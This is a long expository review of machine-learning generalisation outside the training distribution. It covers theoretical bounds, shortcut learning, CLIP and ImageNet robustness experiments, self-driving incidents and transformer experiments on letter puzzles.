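Learning theory can guarantee good results on new examples if they come from the training distribution. Wilson relies partly on such a guarantee, the countable-hypothesis bound. A *hypothesis* h is one complete rule that a model could learn. Its average error on n independent training examples is R̂(h), and its expected error on a new example from the same distribution is R(h). Before looking at the data, we give each hypothesis a prior probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

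R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Δ is the largest possible difference between two errors, which is 1 if every answer is simply right or wrong.

The proof starts with one hypothesis h chosen in advance. When Δ is 1, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this limit equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the square root above. Across all hypotheses, the probabilities δP(h) add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every hypothesis at once, including whichever one training finds.

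We can base P(h) on the size of the model's file after compression. If the file has C bits, log 1/P(h) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C. For a million bits this comes to about 693,175. Choosing 95% confidence makes log 1/δ about 3. With 100 million training examples, the gap is

√(693,178 / 200,000,000) ≈ 0.059

A model that gets 3% of its training examples wrong will therefore get at most about 9% of new examples wrong, with 95% confidence. If the smallest file that could store what the model learned had 10 billion bits, the limit on the gap between the two error rates would be 5.9, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. So the guarantee depends on this compressed size, which can be small even for a model with a huge number of weights. The examples in an LLM's training text aren't independent, but Wilson cites adapted versions of the bound that allow for this.

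R(h) is an average over the training distribution, so it measures error only on that distribution. If the distribution contains only even numbers, copy and zero-last both have an expected error of zero. A model can also fail consistently on a familiar kind of input and still have a low expected error. If it gets one type of question wrong every time, and that type makes up 1% of the distribution, the expected error rises by at most 0.01.

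### What remains after a distribution shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a learner that has plenty of labelled examples from one distribution but has to work on another. For yes-or-no questions, a simple bound of the kind they developed is

R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + d(P_old, P_new) + E_old|f_old − f_new|

The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The functions f_old and f_new give the correct answers before and after the shift, so the last term is the share of old inputs whose correct answer has changed.

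Suppose a camera system that judges whether the road ahead is blocked is wrong on 2% of images from the old distribution. It is then used in a region where 30% of images show snow, which never appeared in training, and the other 70% are like the old images. The distance between the old and new distributions is 0.30. Suppose also that 1% of the old images show a barrier that now lifts automatically, so it no longer counts as blocking the road. The error in the new region is then at most 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.33.

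If the system fails on every snowy image, its error could be as high as 32%, close to the bound. But if it handles snow as well as it handles rain, its error might be only 2% or 3%. The bound covers both cases because it doesn't depend on how the system responds to snow.

More training data of the old kind doesn't help much. In a lecture, Tian (2024) gives a related bound for a learner that picks a rule from a fixed family. One term in the bound accounts for learning from a limited number of examples, and it shrinks as that number grows. Two other terms, twice the distance between the distributions and twice the change in correct answers, don't shrink with more data. In the camera example, these two add up to 0.62 even with unlimited old images.

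For a learner trained on even numbers and tested on odd ones, the two distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound allows any error. Copy, with an error of 0 on the odd numbers, and zero-last, with an error of 1, both satisfy it. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee success, but this doesn't prove that the learner will fail, which critics who hold the strong version of the argument need to show.

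### Prompts with zero probability

Someone might hope that an LLM's enormous training set leaves no such gaps. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, explain why even unlimited data wouldn't necessarily close them. Test loss is the average loss on held-out text from the training distribution:

L = Σ p(x) ℓ(x)

The sum runs over all possible prompts x, where p(x) is the probability of the prompt in the training distribution and ℓ(x) is the model's expected loss on the next token. If p(x) is 0, the way the model continues the prompt doesn't affect L. Two models can therefore both have the lowest possible test loss and still behave differently on every such prompt. Researchers call this behaviour *non-identifiable*, meaning that a perfect fit to the distribution doesn't determine it.

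Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny artificial language. Every string in it consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, such as *aabb* or *aaabbb*. Its strings obey two rules:

- *Counting:* the numbers of a's and b's are equal.
- *Order:* no a comes after a b.

A prompt such as *abaa* already breaks the order rule, so it has zero probability in the language. A model can still satisfy the counting rule by adding *bb*. If it does, it has applied the counting rule independently of the order rule, although the two always occurred together in training.

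The researchers trained a small transformer with five layers on strings of up to 256 letters, then gave it prompts of eight letters. Only five of the 256 possible prompts can begin or form a valid string. The model completed 43.7% of the other 251 according to the counting rule, on average over 20 training runs with different random seeds. An untrained model scored zero.

They also trained two comparison models with added examples of how to continue impossible prompts. One model's examples broke the counting rule, and the other's followed it.

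| Model | Loss on held-out strings | Impossible prompts completed by the counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples that follow the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The models behave very differently despite having nearly the same loss. The comparison models had extra data, so they don't show what ordinary training is likely to produce. The spread among the ordinary runs is more informative. Their scores ranged from 34% to 63%, even though the runs differed only in random seed.

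The 43.7% score supports neither extreme. The training loss didn't reward the model for following the counting rule on these prompts, so its success must come from the inductive bias of the transformer and its training procedure. But a model that had fully separated the two rules would have scored 100%, and this one failed more than half the time.

Strange prompts to a real LLM usually have a tiny probability rather than zero probability. In principle, this means only one set of predictions fits perfectly, but in practice it makes little difference. Suppose one prompt in a billion is of a certain kind, and a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. The loss on each such prompt rises by about 6.2, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000000062, which no realistic test would detect.

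Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning. They start with an idealised model that can infer a task from examples in its prompt, then construct a second model that matches it arbitrarily closely on the training distribution but gets the answer wrong when the prompt contains a long series of examples. Low loss therefore can't fully explain why real LLMs learn from examples in their prompts. Something in their design or training must favour models that can.

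### Do networks only interpolate?

Critics often sum up the limit by saying that neural networks interpolate but cannot extrapolate. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus concluded from this that nobody can trust such systems in open-ended settings.

Whether the slogan is true depends on what counts as lying between the training examples. By a common definition, a point lies between them if it is in their *convex hull*, the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that new examples almost never fall inside the hull when each example consists of more than about a hundred numbers.

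They begin with a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the earlier points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points, and even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. So many points are needed because high-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume near the surface. In a ball with 100 dimensions, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also concludes that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation, even when the new data come from the training distribution.

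Networks don't interpolate among pixels, and Balestriero and colleagues found that an image network rarely interpolates among its learned features either. The network describes each picture by 512 numbers, and they used a million training pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they looked at only ten of the 512 numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull. With twenty numbers it was 26%, and with thirty it was 1%.

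So image classifiers that work well on new photographs are extrapolating nearly all the time, and the slogan is false in its geometric sense. But this doesn't answer the critics' real concern, because the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures and so were familiar in the sense that matters for the bounds above. An input can also be inside the hull and still be very strange. If we average a training photograph of a dog with one of a motorway, pixel by pixel, the result is inside the hull by definition, but few training sets contain anything like it.

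Marcus defines the training space differently again, counting a new combination of familiar yes-or-no features as inside it. Geometrically, each such combination is a corner of a cube, and no corner is an average of the others. A network that copies an even number it has never seen is therefore interpolating by Marcus's definition and extrapolating by the geometric one.

Whether a number lies outside the training data also depends on how it is represented. The row of digits 0111 lies outside the training space of the even numbers because no even number ends in 1, but the quantity it stands for, 7, lies between 6 and 8. For one of their successful networks, Mitchell and colleagues converted the digits to a single number and fitted a straight line, which gave the right answers for the odd numbers and would also work for much larger ones.

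Mitchell and colleagues describe a reply to Marcus in which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich took this reasoning further, arguing that no method extrapolates. He held that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. If so, the inability to extrapolate would not be specific to networks, since it would apply to people as well. The question then is whether a network learns representations that make the right cases look alike. For LLMs, the answer depends on what they learn internally, which we can't determine from the geometry or the test loss.

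### Simplicity, and who decides what is simple

Neural networks have inductive biases even when their designers didn't plan them. Reizinger and colleagues review several findings that point to a bias towards simple functions. Networks that compute yes-or-no functions tend towards ones whose outputs are easy to compress. Networks also seem to learn roughly linear functions early in training and more complicated ones later. Many of these results come from simplified mathematical models, so they are only a partial guide to LLMs. Wilson thinks transformers have a mild bias towards solutions that compress the data.

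This bias is useful because much real-world data has a simple structure. But simplicity depends on how a learner represents a rule. In English, "copy the number" is shorter than "copy the first three digits, then write 0". A common measure of simplicity for networks is the sum of the squared weights, and by that measure the second rule is simpler. If each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, copy needs four weights of 1, for a total of 4, while zero-last needs only three, for a total of 3. Gradient descent that starts with every weight at zero will therefore learn zero-last, so the simplicity bias leads the network to the answer people reject.

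A slight change could reverse the result again. Wilson describes a penalty on differences between weights that a convolutional network would force to be equal. The training data do not affect w₄ in the even-number network, so even a weak penalty of this kind would move it towards the weights that copy the other digits. The network could still learn separate rules for different positions if they were needed to fit the data.

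The activation function, the formula each unit applies to its total input, also affects behaviour outside the training data. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), researchers trained networks to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on numbers from −20 to 20. With every nonlinear activation function, the error rose sharply outside the training range, though it rose less when the function could become almost a straight line. A purely linear unit would have solved the task, but it can learn only straight lines. Marcus makes the same point about his simplest networks, which can extend a rule like "double the input" to any number but could never learn a telephone directory.

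*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) follows up the experiment on a's and b's with several artificial languages and network designs. It also outlines a theory of the ideal bias for extending rules to impossible prompts. The theory draws on the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives a rule a probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If the shortest program for copy were ten bits shorter than the one for zero-last, copy would start out about 1,000 times more probable. But no general method can calculate K, and its value depends on the programming language, so even this ideal requires choosing a starting point.

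### People face the same limit

This theory also applies to people, because it doesn't depend on silicon or gradient descent. A person looking at the list of even numbers could also choose any of the 4.3 billion rules that fit it. The people Marcus asked informally all chose the copy rule, which shows that they share a bias towards treating every digit alike.

That bias is easy to remove. Mitchell and Bowers imagine the same task with different symbols in each position and the output symbols in a scrambled order, so the input !h\*7@ might go with the output 8j?:y. The task is the same for a network with separate weights, but a person could no longer see that it involves copying. They expect people would then find it much harder to extend the pattern to a new symbol.

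People also generalise narrowly in some tasks where a general rule would serve them better. *Relations between Variables* describes an experiment in which people used a computer mouse to point at targets while the researchers secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The participants learned to compensate at those locations, but their correction became much weaker further away, whereas someone who had learned a general rule would have applied it everywhere.

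A model can still succeed far outside its data when its bias suits the problem. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's law of gravity in 1705 to predict the return of a comet whose orbit took twice as long as any Newton had known. Older astronomical models could fit the known planets as closely as needed by adding more circles for each one, but those circles did not help predict the orbit of a new comet. Newton's law worked because it applied the same rule to every body, much as shared weights apply the same rule to every digit.

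The theory therefore supports the moderate version of the critics' argument, because good performance on the training distribution doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. The strong version also assumes that training on text never gives a model the biases it would need. Marcus's proof doesn't show this for transformers.

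## How do other deep learning systems fare on unfamiliar data, and does broader training help?

In theory, a network could perform anywhere from perfectly to terribly outside its training distribution, so we need experiments to find out how well networks do. Researchers have run most of these experiments on image classifiers.

### Learning the wrong rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of deep learning to shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on new examples from the same distribution, but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work.

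One of their examples is a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by detecting a metal token that appeared on that hospital's X-rays. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could guess fairly well from the hospital alone.

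A made-up example shows how training can lead to this. Suppose half the scans come from hospital A, where 40% show pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 2% do. A network that ignores the image does best by giving every scan a 21% probability of pneumonia, for an average loss of 0.51. If it detects the token, it can give 40% for A and 2% for B, and the loss falls to 0.39. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the weights that detect the token, although they detect nothing in the lungs.

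A test on new scans from the same two hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem. On those scans, the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. At a third hospital, where either every scan has the same token or none has one, all patients get the same probability and the figure falls to 50%, which is chance.

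The third hospital's X-rays would look ordinary to a doctor. A change that a person barely notices can make a shortcut useless, which is one reason it's hard to predict where these systems will fail.

Geirhos and colleagues also produced a shortcut deliberately. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on similar pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. It had learned to classify by location, which fit the training data as well as shape or size did.

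A convolutional network couldn't have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. But convolutional networks often rely on texture instead. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

Animals learn shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues also doubted that larger datasets would solve the problem. Cows usually stand on grass, so even a much larger collection of ordinary photographs will mostly show them there.

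### Old classifiers on new pictures

ImageNet, the source of the 2012 classifier's training pictures, became the standard test of image recognition, and a deep learning model passed human accuracy on it in 2015. Researchers then built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following the original procedure. Most ImageNet classifiers were about 12 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, although people do equally well on both sets, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022).

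Other tests used sketches, paintings, or household objects photographed from odd angles. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that ResNet-101, a widely used convolutional network, made five times as many mistakes on seven such tests as on ImageNet.

Rohan Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that a classifier's ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted its accuracy on shifted pictures quite well. If we convert each accuracy *a* to log(a / (1 − a)), the relationship is close to a straight line. Classifiers that did better on ImageNet usually did better on shifted pictures too, but they were still less accurate on those than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

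Taori and colleagues used this line to define *effective robustness*:

ρ = (accuracy on shifted pictures) − β(accuracy on ordinary pictures)

Here β gives the shifted accuracy we would expect from an ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy. Suppose classifiers that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2. A new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

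Effective robustness measures how much better a classifier does on unfamiliar images than its accuracy on familiar ones predicts. Training on a random part of ImageNet instead of the whole set lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so more pictures of the same kind improved accuracy on unfamiliar images only as much as the gain on familiar ones predicted. Several years of research into better training techniques hadn't produced a large gain in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles, either.

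These results supported at least the moderate version of the critics' second step. But nearly all the classifiers had learned from ImageNet or adapted to it in a final stage of training. Radford and colleagues pointed out that this made it hard to tell how much of the weakness came from deep learning and how much from ImageNet.

### CLIP and the effect of broader data

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP is the closest precedent for LLMs among image classifiers because it also learned from a huge, varied collection that nobody had labelled by hand for the purpose.

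CLIP has two networks. One converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. In each training step, the program takes N pictures with their N captions and calculates the similarity of each picture with each caption. It then adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the N correct pairs and lower that of the N² − N incorrect ones. With N = 32,768, there are about a billion incorrect pairs. The loss is again cross-entropy, so the learning principle is the same as in the tea example, with captions in place of words.

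To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the most similar, so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels. The best CLIP model matched ResNet-101 on ImageNet but did far better on the shifted tests. On ImageNetV2, for example, its accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with 12 for ResNet-101. Overall, CLIP models reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

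CLIP lost much of this advantage when Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to its internal features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 2.8 on sketches. The extra training helped almost only with pictures collected in the same way as ImageNet's.

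#### What made CLIP more robust?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and the loss function.

To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on these pictures with their captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both models did about as well on unfamiliar pictures as earlier classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, so captions alone didn't make a model robust.

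They also tried the reverse, training a network on about 15 million varied Flickr pictures without using the captions. They then taught it ImageNet's categories using labels found by searching the captions for category names. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two models had similar effective robustness. Prompts and the loss function also made little difference, and earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the more diverse pictures in its training data.

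This result weakens the argument that systems built on the same principles will fail in the same ways, because training on a different collection of pictures greatly reduced the gap without a new learning principle. It also raises a problem for the defenders, because the internet is full of sketches and paintings, so tests that differed from the ImageNet classifiers' training data may have resembled CLIP's.

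#### Removing near-copies

Radford and colleagues checked whether CLIP's training data contained duplicates of pictures from 35 test datasets. They found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But training pictures can improve test scores without being duplicates.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, therefore used a stricter filter. They combined about 200 million web pictures with ImageNet's training set. For each sketch in a test set, they removed every web picture that resembled the sketch more closely than any ImageNet training picture did. This removed 8.3 million pictures, and they trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

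CLIP trained on the filtered data scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% without the filter. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score only about 14%. So near-copies explained a small part of CLIP's advantage, and something else in the data explained most of it. But the filter left many other sketches in the training set, so the model could still learn what drawings look like without a close match for a particular test sketch.

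#### Removing whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web pictures as natural, ambiguous, or *renditions*, which include sketches, paintings and cartoons. They used these labels to build automatic filters strict enough that about 98% of the pictures selected for a category belonged there. The filters selected 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions from the web collection. They also found that the earlier filtered collection still contained at least about 11 million renditions.

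The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on equal numbers of pictures from different mixtures, and cleaned the test sets with the same filters. On renditions, the model trained only on natural pictures scored 17.8%, while one trained on a random sample of the web collection scored 39.6%. A third model, trained with 13 million of the natural pictures replaced by renditions, scored 40.8%. All three scored between 37% and 40% on natural pictures, so the first model wasn't worse in general. The relative loss on renditions stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

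They conclude that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalising outside the training distribution. This is fair for most of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but it goes too far for CLIP as a whole. The model trained on natural pictures still did far better than guessing on renditions. In another experiment, models that had seen more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from natural pictures was useful for renditions too.

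#### Can other styles help?

A web collection contains many styles, and a new style may be easier for a model that has already learned several others. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using much smaller training sets that they fully controlled. All their CLIP models had seen photographs of certain objects and were tested on sketches of those objects, but the researchers varied what else the models had seen. The other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and very simple drawings called quickdraws.

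| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no added sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects that were among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same four styles, plus sketches of the tested objects themselves | 44.3% |

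The rise from 19.5% to 30.1% is good evidence of real generalisation, because the researchers had added no sketches. It closed a little under half of the gap between the first and last rows. The rest closed only when they added sketches, and the best result required sketches of the tested objects.

Surprisingly, the third row shows that adding sketches made the model slightly worse at recognizing sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a hundred objects, a model can learn that sketches always show one of those hundred, and it will then mislabel sketches of anything else. To check, they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that weren't possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

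Diverse training also failed for quickdraws, no matter how many other styles the models had seen. The researchers found that quickdraws shared fewer of the models' internal features with other styles. Where the models generalised well, they used the same features and internal pathways for an object in several styles. This resembles Dietterich's view that successful extrapolation depends on a representation in which old and new cases look alike.

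*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests whether CLIP can handle familiar things in new combinations. It uses real pictures whose combinations of concepts never occur in the pretraining data, and finds that the frequency of the individual concepts in that data predicts how well CLIP does.

Broad training data also doesn't protect against every kind of change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP isn't robust to artificial distortions or to *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

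The CLIP experiments give some support to the defenders' reply from data. Broader training can greatly improve results on a fixed set of unusual tests, partly because it produces more general features and partly because the training data now includes examples similar to the tests. Only experiments that control the training data can separate these effects. Outsiders can't run such experiments on most commercial LLMs, so success on a test that was hard for older systems isn't enough to show that a new system generalises further.

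### Animals in front of new cameras

The problem still matters for scientists who use image classifiers. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that biologists often use a model's score on a standard test to claim that it will work elsewhere. One of their examples is a network trained on more than 3 million pictures from 18 studies across the United States, taken by *camera traps*, which photograph passing animals automatically. The network identified about 97% of the animals correctly within its training domain, but its accuracy fell as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region.

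This network was trained on more than twice as many pictures as an ImageNet classifier. But a camera trap stays in one place and can take thousands of pictures of the same trees, so 3 million pictures may show far fewer than 3 million different scenes. As with CLIP, the difference between the amount and the diversity of training data could matter here.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray add that a better test score may not even identify the better model. In one study of bird flocks, the models that scored highest on standard measures of posture weren't the most accurate when researchers checked their results by hand. This doesn't necessarily contradict the straight line that Taori and colleagues found for ImageNet classifiers, because the ImageNet tests all measured whether a model could name an object. The bird researchers wanted the models' outputs for a further purpose, and a score can leave out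 what matters for that purpose. Even where the line holds, it has to be fitted separately for each new kind of data, so a biologist can't use it to predict how a model will do in a forest where nobody has tested it.

Their article is a short opinion piece, and the camera-trap result dates from 2020, so it doesn't show how well the newest models do. They also write that a model has "no ability" to identify cases outside the visual distributions of its training. The results with sketches contradict this, since models can do much worse on a new style and still do far better than chance. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the "no ability" claim. They want researchers to publish their test pictures, state the conditions in which a score should hold, and provide online tools that let others try a model on their own pictures before relying on it.

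### Which driving failures came from unfamiliar data?

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes how deep learning systems can struggle with unfamiliar inputs, such as lane markings partly covered by snow and traffic signs partly hidden by a branch. A human driver can work out where the hidden part of the line is. Engineers often respond by collecting more pictures of the problem, which she compares to putting a finger in a dyke, because every new sensor or condition may require more data.

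The sketch experiments suggest she is partly right. Training on pictures of the exact problem helped most, but training on other styles also helped, so engineers may not need examples of every combination of sign, branch and weather.

The incidents in her later article in IEEE Spectrum are more mixed:

| Incident | What went wrong | Was the situation unfamiliar to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| A Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus in March 2023 | A model assumed the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data | Possibly |
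| A Cruise robotaxi stopped in the middle of a left turn in June 2022, and an oncoming car hit it | The robotaxi predicted that the other car would turn, although it was going too fast to do so | Probably not |
| Cars from several makers braked hard for no obvious reason (*phantom braking*) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cruise robotaxis drove through firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines | The cars didn't respond properly to an emergency | Very likely |
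| Some 20 Cruise robotaxis caused a traffic jam | They lost their connection to the operations centre | The direct cause was the lost connection |

Cummings uses the bus crash to illustrate what happens when a fleet moves to a city with different buses and its model no longer fits, which would be a distribution shift. But Cruise's explanation, as she reports it, doesn't establish that articulated buses were rare in the training data. The system also had correct lidar data but gave more weight to a wrong assumption, so combining the sensor data differently might have prevented the crash without new training data.

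Phantom braking is even harder to interpret. By May 2022 the US road-safety regulator had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and a year later Cummings wrote that the cause was still unknown. She mentions shadows as a possible trigger, but shadows are common on roads, so braking for them may not be a failure on unfamiliar data.

Unnecessary braking can also result from deliberate caution. Suppose hitting an obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing. A car should then brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1/101, or about 1%. Even if its probabilities are perfectly accurate, it will usually be braking for nothing when the probability is just above this threshold. This may not be what happened in the Teslas, but it shows that a strange-looking error doesn't have to come from unfamiliar data.

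More recently Cummings tested driver-assistance systems by having cars drive towards an inflatable dummy on a test track at 40 miles per hour, a couple of hundred times. She told Physics Today that one system on the market couldn't reliably detect a pedestrian. Pedestrians are among the most common things a car's cameras record, so a failure to detect real ones would be worse than the distribution argument predicts. But an inflatable dummy may resemble the network's training data less than a real person does.

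Her cases are good evidence that driving systems make serious errors, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar data caused them. Her comparison with language models depends on unfamiliar data being the cause.

### Safer on average, worse in a blackout

A car can handle unfamiliar situations badly and still be safer overall than a human driver. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles in all conditions. A robotaxi has 1 per million in ordinary conditions and 100 per million in unusual ones. If unusual conditions make up 0.1% of its miles, its average is

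0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.1 crashes per million miles

The robotaxi is then nearly four times as safe as a human driver on average, but 25 times as dangerous in unusual conditions. If those conditions make up more than about 3% of its miles, it is more dangerous than a human driver overall. A good safety record in one city may therefore not carry over to another with more snow or roadworks. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to real crash rates.

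The figures Cummings gave in 2023 don't show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. She counted at least 25 deaths in the United States linked to automotive AI since 2016, but that includes driver-assistance systems with a person at the wheel, and the count is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. She also wrote that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of human drivers, but a car that brakes too readily could have more of these collisions and fewer crashes of other kinds.

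Waymo's robotaxis have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, enough to encounter many rare situations. In December 2025, one of these affected much of the San Francisco fleet at once. During a power cut, which can leave traffic signals dark, the cars stopped and blocked traffic across the city. Cummings told Physics Today that the cars were waiting for a response from their remote operators.

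Cummings explained in IEEE Spectrum that companies design self-driving cars to stop when they can't resolve their uncertainty. This is some evidence against her broader claim that such systems can't assess whether their own estimates are good enough, since a car needs some measure of uncertainty to trigger the stop. When that measure works, the car can stop and cause a delay rather than risk a collision. It doesn't help when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate, as may have happened with the articulated bus.

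A single car can reasonably stop when its software can't handle a situation, but the same event may stop hundreds of cars with the same software, all needing help from the same operators. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, so a power cut is less likely to stop them all at once. Crash rates largely leave out this kind of failure, because a stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

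## Do language models get worse as tasks move away from their training data?

The makers of an ImageNet classifier know which pictures it learned from, but most companies that sell LLMs don't publish their training text, which may include much of what people have put on the internet. This leads to the objection that nobody can test whether LLMs fail outside their training data. No result would count against a critic who says they do, because the critic can say that the data must have contained something similar whenever a model solves a strange problem, and that the problem lay outside the data whenever it fails.

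Researchers have tried to get around this by training a small model on data they made themselves, changing the rule of a familiar task to a rare one, or using problems that nobody had published when the model's training ended.

Only the first method guarantees inputs outside the training distribution. But to test the moderate version of the critics' argument, researchers need only compare more and less familiar tasks, and they can often tell how familiar a task is by counting examples of it in public collections of web text.

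### Small models with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained transformers from scratch on artificial letter puzzles. They wanted to study the *chain of thought*, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Each puzzle gives a string of letters and the operations to apply to it, in order. There were two main operations:

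- *Rotate:* replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z.
- *Shift:* move the first letter to the end.

To rotate and then shift APPLE, the model should write NCCYR as the intermediate step and CCYRN as the answer. The table gives examples from the training and test data. BLEU measures how much the output overlaps with the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

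| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Steps and answer all correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations as in the test | Same operations as in training | 100% | 1 |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 0.01% | 0.69 |
| Rotate–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 0.45 |
| Rotate–rotate | Shift–shift | 0% | 0.29 |

We can learn little about reasoning from the last two rows. A model trained from scratch can learn what "shift" means only from examples, and these models saw none. A person who had seen only rotations couldn't have known what "shift" did either.

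The second row is a fairer test because the models had practised both operations. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time, but almost never the correct answer. In their training data, whenever the first operation was a shift, the second was a rotation. The data fitted both "after a shift, rotate" and "do what the second instruction says", just as the even numbers fitted both copy and zero-last. The models seem to have learned the first, narrower rule.

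A correct answer can also be misleading. Models trained only on rotate–shift got every shift–rotate answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that applies them in the order it learned will still reach the right answer.

The models also failed when the length changed. After training on strings of four letters, they couldn't solve puzzles with three or five letters, and they often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained on puzzles with a certain number of steps did badly on puzzles with a different number. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the prompt also lowered accuracy.

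The researchers then added a few examples of the missing kind to the training data. The models learned the new combination quickly once these examples made up about 0.015% of the data. This supports the defenders' reply about training data, since a collection the size of the internet contains at least a few examples of many unusual tasks.

Small models trained on letter puzzles may not represent large ones trained on the internet, but Zhao, Tan and colleagues got similar results with models from 62,000 to 3 billion weights. They also *fine-tuned* two existing LLMs, with 8 and 14 billion weights, meaning they continued the models' training on new data, in this case the puzzles. These models showed the same trends.

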